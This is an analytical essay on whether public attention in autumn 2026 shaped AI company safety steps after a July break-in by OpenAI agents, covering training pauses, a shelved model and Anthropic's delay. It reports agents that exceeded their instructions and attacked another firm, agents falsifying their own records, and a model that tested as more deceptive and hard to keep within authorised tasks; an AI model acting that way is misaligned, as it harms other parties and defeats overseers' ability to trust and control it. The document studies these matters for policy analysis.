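Search data is even harder to interpret. In mid-October, *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reported that American searches for "AI" were falling while searches for "super intelligence", President Trump's new name for it, had tripled. Some people may have switched terms, and most people who search for "AI" are probably not looking for news about its dangers.

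Saad found that other issues led voters' priorities in late October, but AI had not led them in September either. The polls therefore show high concern about AI in September and low salience throughout the autumn, but not how quickly attention fell between September and late October.

Two measures could answer the question. One is a monthly count of news stories about losing control of AI. The other comes from a survey the Existential Risk Observatory has repeated since December 2022, in which it asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century and counts how many mention AI. Because the question doesn't mention AI, it comes closer to measuring what people are already thinking about.

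Officials kept acting after the initial news coverage had passed. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can last for years and force a company to hand over documents, even if public attention has moved elsewhere.

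### What the companies did, and the reasons they gave

| Step | When it became public | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused model training | By 30 July | The break-in |
| Anthropic called for slower progress and promised to admit evaluators | Mid-September | Faster AI progress and the break-in |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests |
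| Anthropic delayed its next training run | 30 November | A higher standard for security and alignment |

The surge of attention in September cannot have caused the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training, and Axios reported this on 30 July, almost six weeks before Coxon's post. OpenAI may have worried about public reaction to the break-in, but it already had a strong reason to stop and find out what its agents had done.

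Anthropic's first step is more consistent with public pressure. By 14 September, six days after Coxon's post, Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) was already assessing new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. But a step can closely follow a scandal without being a response to it. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon's post, and companies rarely choose a director in a day.

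In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives two reasons for the company's change of position. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also fears that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in July, could cause catastrophic damage. Both reasons predate Coxon's post. Amodei also cites METR's report, which came out less than two weeks before the post, so he may already have been planning the essay. Public attention probably affected when he spoke, and perhaps how far he went, more than what he believed.

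OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest to explain. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped a release planned for October because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Those results are a sufficient reason not to release it, but public pressure may also have affected how bad a result managers were willing to accept. They made the decision less than three weeks after Coxon's post, and after the break-in, another set of agents that exceeded their instructions would have been especially embarrassing. To separate the effect of the test results from that of public pressure, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI did with a similar result in a year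 when it received less public attention.

### A delay that no incident prompted

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei made the announcement in a sequel to his September essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

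*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the six-week delay was meant mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei writes that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

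If this is accurate, an undisclosed accident at Anthropic was not the cause, but public pressure or the break-in at OpenAI could still have been. Amodei had written in September that every leading company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post suggested other explanations. One wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway, in which case the pause would be safety-washing. Another thought the company had time to wait because its Chinese competitors were falling behind and safety problems had already slowed OpenAI down. Both explanations are plausible, though neither reader had inside knowledge, and under either one Anthropic would have given up little by pausing.

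Anthropic also had to consider its own safety policy, since it had said on 10 November that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The California lawsuit is a less likely cause of the delay. It was against a different company, and since the training run was due to start in November, Anthropic may have decided to delay it before the state sued.

### Staff, buyers and shareholders

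In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the general public only a small part in his account of what makes AI companies change. He recalls that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

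This account flatters Anthropic, and Amodei gives no figures, but it fits other evidence from these months. Staff wrote the July letter, a former employee set off the September surge, and another employee made it much bigger. Losing scarce engineers also hurts a company more than losing the same number of subscribers.

Business customers may also matter more than the public. The break-in gave companies a commercial reason to work on alignment even if voters lost interest, because a firm that buys an AI agent doesn't want it to attack another firm. Gioino (2026) writes in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. Anthropic could therefore have expected a delay to help its sales, and perhaps its share sale.

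However, a company can avoid another incident like the one involving Hugging Face by preventing only the incidents that outsiders can notice, which weakens the commercial incentive. It can do this by making its agents better aligned or just by containing them more tightly. Better containment is worth having, but if it prevents every visible incident while the agents' behaviour stays the same, buyers will stop worrying too early.

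Gioino also argues that the general public may react badly to talk about safety. Airlines have long avoided the word "safe" in their advertising because it makes passengers think of crashes. Similarly, a company that keeps warning about AI may reassure specialists but convince everyone else that all AI companies, including itself, are dangerous. If she is right, companies have a reason to say less about hidden risks, to avoid alarming ordinary customers.

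It is therefore more plausible that public attention brought some decisions forward and made it harder to release a doubtful model than that public anger forced the companies to act. OpenAI's pause came too early for public anger to have forced it, and the other steps had sufficient causes inside the companies. These events aren't enough to establish how large any such effect was.

### How large the steps were

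The public anger in September was better directed than most because Coxon's warning, unlike the votes on data centres, was about a hidden risk, losing control of AI. But the warning did not include a specific demand, and politicians made their own proposals to ban superintelligence, pause development or negotiate a treaty. The public may also have been thinking of a different danger. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from its September poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

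The companies' steps addressed more specific risks than the public pressure did. OpenAI held back a model because of how it behaved in tests customers never see, and Anthropic delayed one partly to protect its weights.

They did much worse on size. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of Anthropic's training delay with a mathematical model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay of about 42 days postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or perhaps 5% to 7% of that time. The main reason is that Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding better methods during the delay, and the new model can use those methods when its training starts.

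Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. His group also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it was always likely to find six weeks inadequate. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, because a delay can badly hurt a company commercially without much changing when dangerous AI arrives.

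The length of this delay may also be a poor measure of its effect on safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the danger falls even if the next model is no less capable when it arrives.

Anthropic made another promise that could slow progress more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Several people have estimated the effects using the AI Futures Project's model.

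| Waiting period for every new frontier model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months* | 3.5 to 5 months* | 126 days |

*For a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland. Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is about a third of a year, while Amodei had hoped pacing would give "an extra year or two". These figures all depend on one model of a process nobody has observed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

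Some critics doubt that such small steps deserve much praise. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after reading the second essay he thought the proposal was closer to 85.

### Whether they will last

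Anthropic announced its delay 83 days after Coxon's post, so at least one step came long after the first wave of attention. But the company could easily end its promises. The 14-day wait is an experiment, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its security is good enough to start training in January. If it lowered its standard, the public would notice only if attention lasted until then or returned.

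It is too early to say whether the steps repaired anything. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it fixed its predecessor's faults, the shelving served its purpose, but customers can't easily tell whether a model has become more honest or only better at passing the tests. Anthropic's evaluators might be able to check whether the company's security improved during the delay, if it lets them look closely and publish what they find.

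One reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That would be a better sign than a delay alone, because those researchers could keep working on hidden problems after January.

### What the public did not ask for

Some of the most useful technical measures were almost absent from public debate. METR wanted AI companies to log incidents like the July break-in systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators would ask what had motivated the agents and how those motives arose in training. The nuclear industry did something similar after Three Mile Island, when it began sharing reports of near misses. METR's request is modest and practical, but it is harder to fit into a viral post than a warning about extinction.

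There was also no popular campaign to protect model weights, although Anthropic named this as a main purpose of its delay. The public said little about agents that falsify their own records or about how companies use unreleased models internally. All the agents in the July attack were running inside OpenAI's own tests, and one of the models was internal and unavailable to customers.

Broad public demand for safety can still help with risks that are hard to see. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Such standards could cover the security of model weights, record-keeping and companies' internal use of their models. But most respondents would not notice if these topics were left out, so the specialists who write the standards would have to include them.
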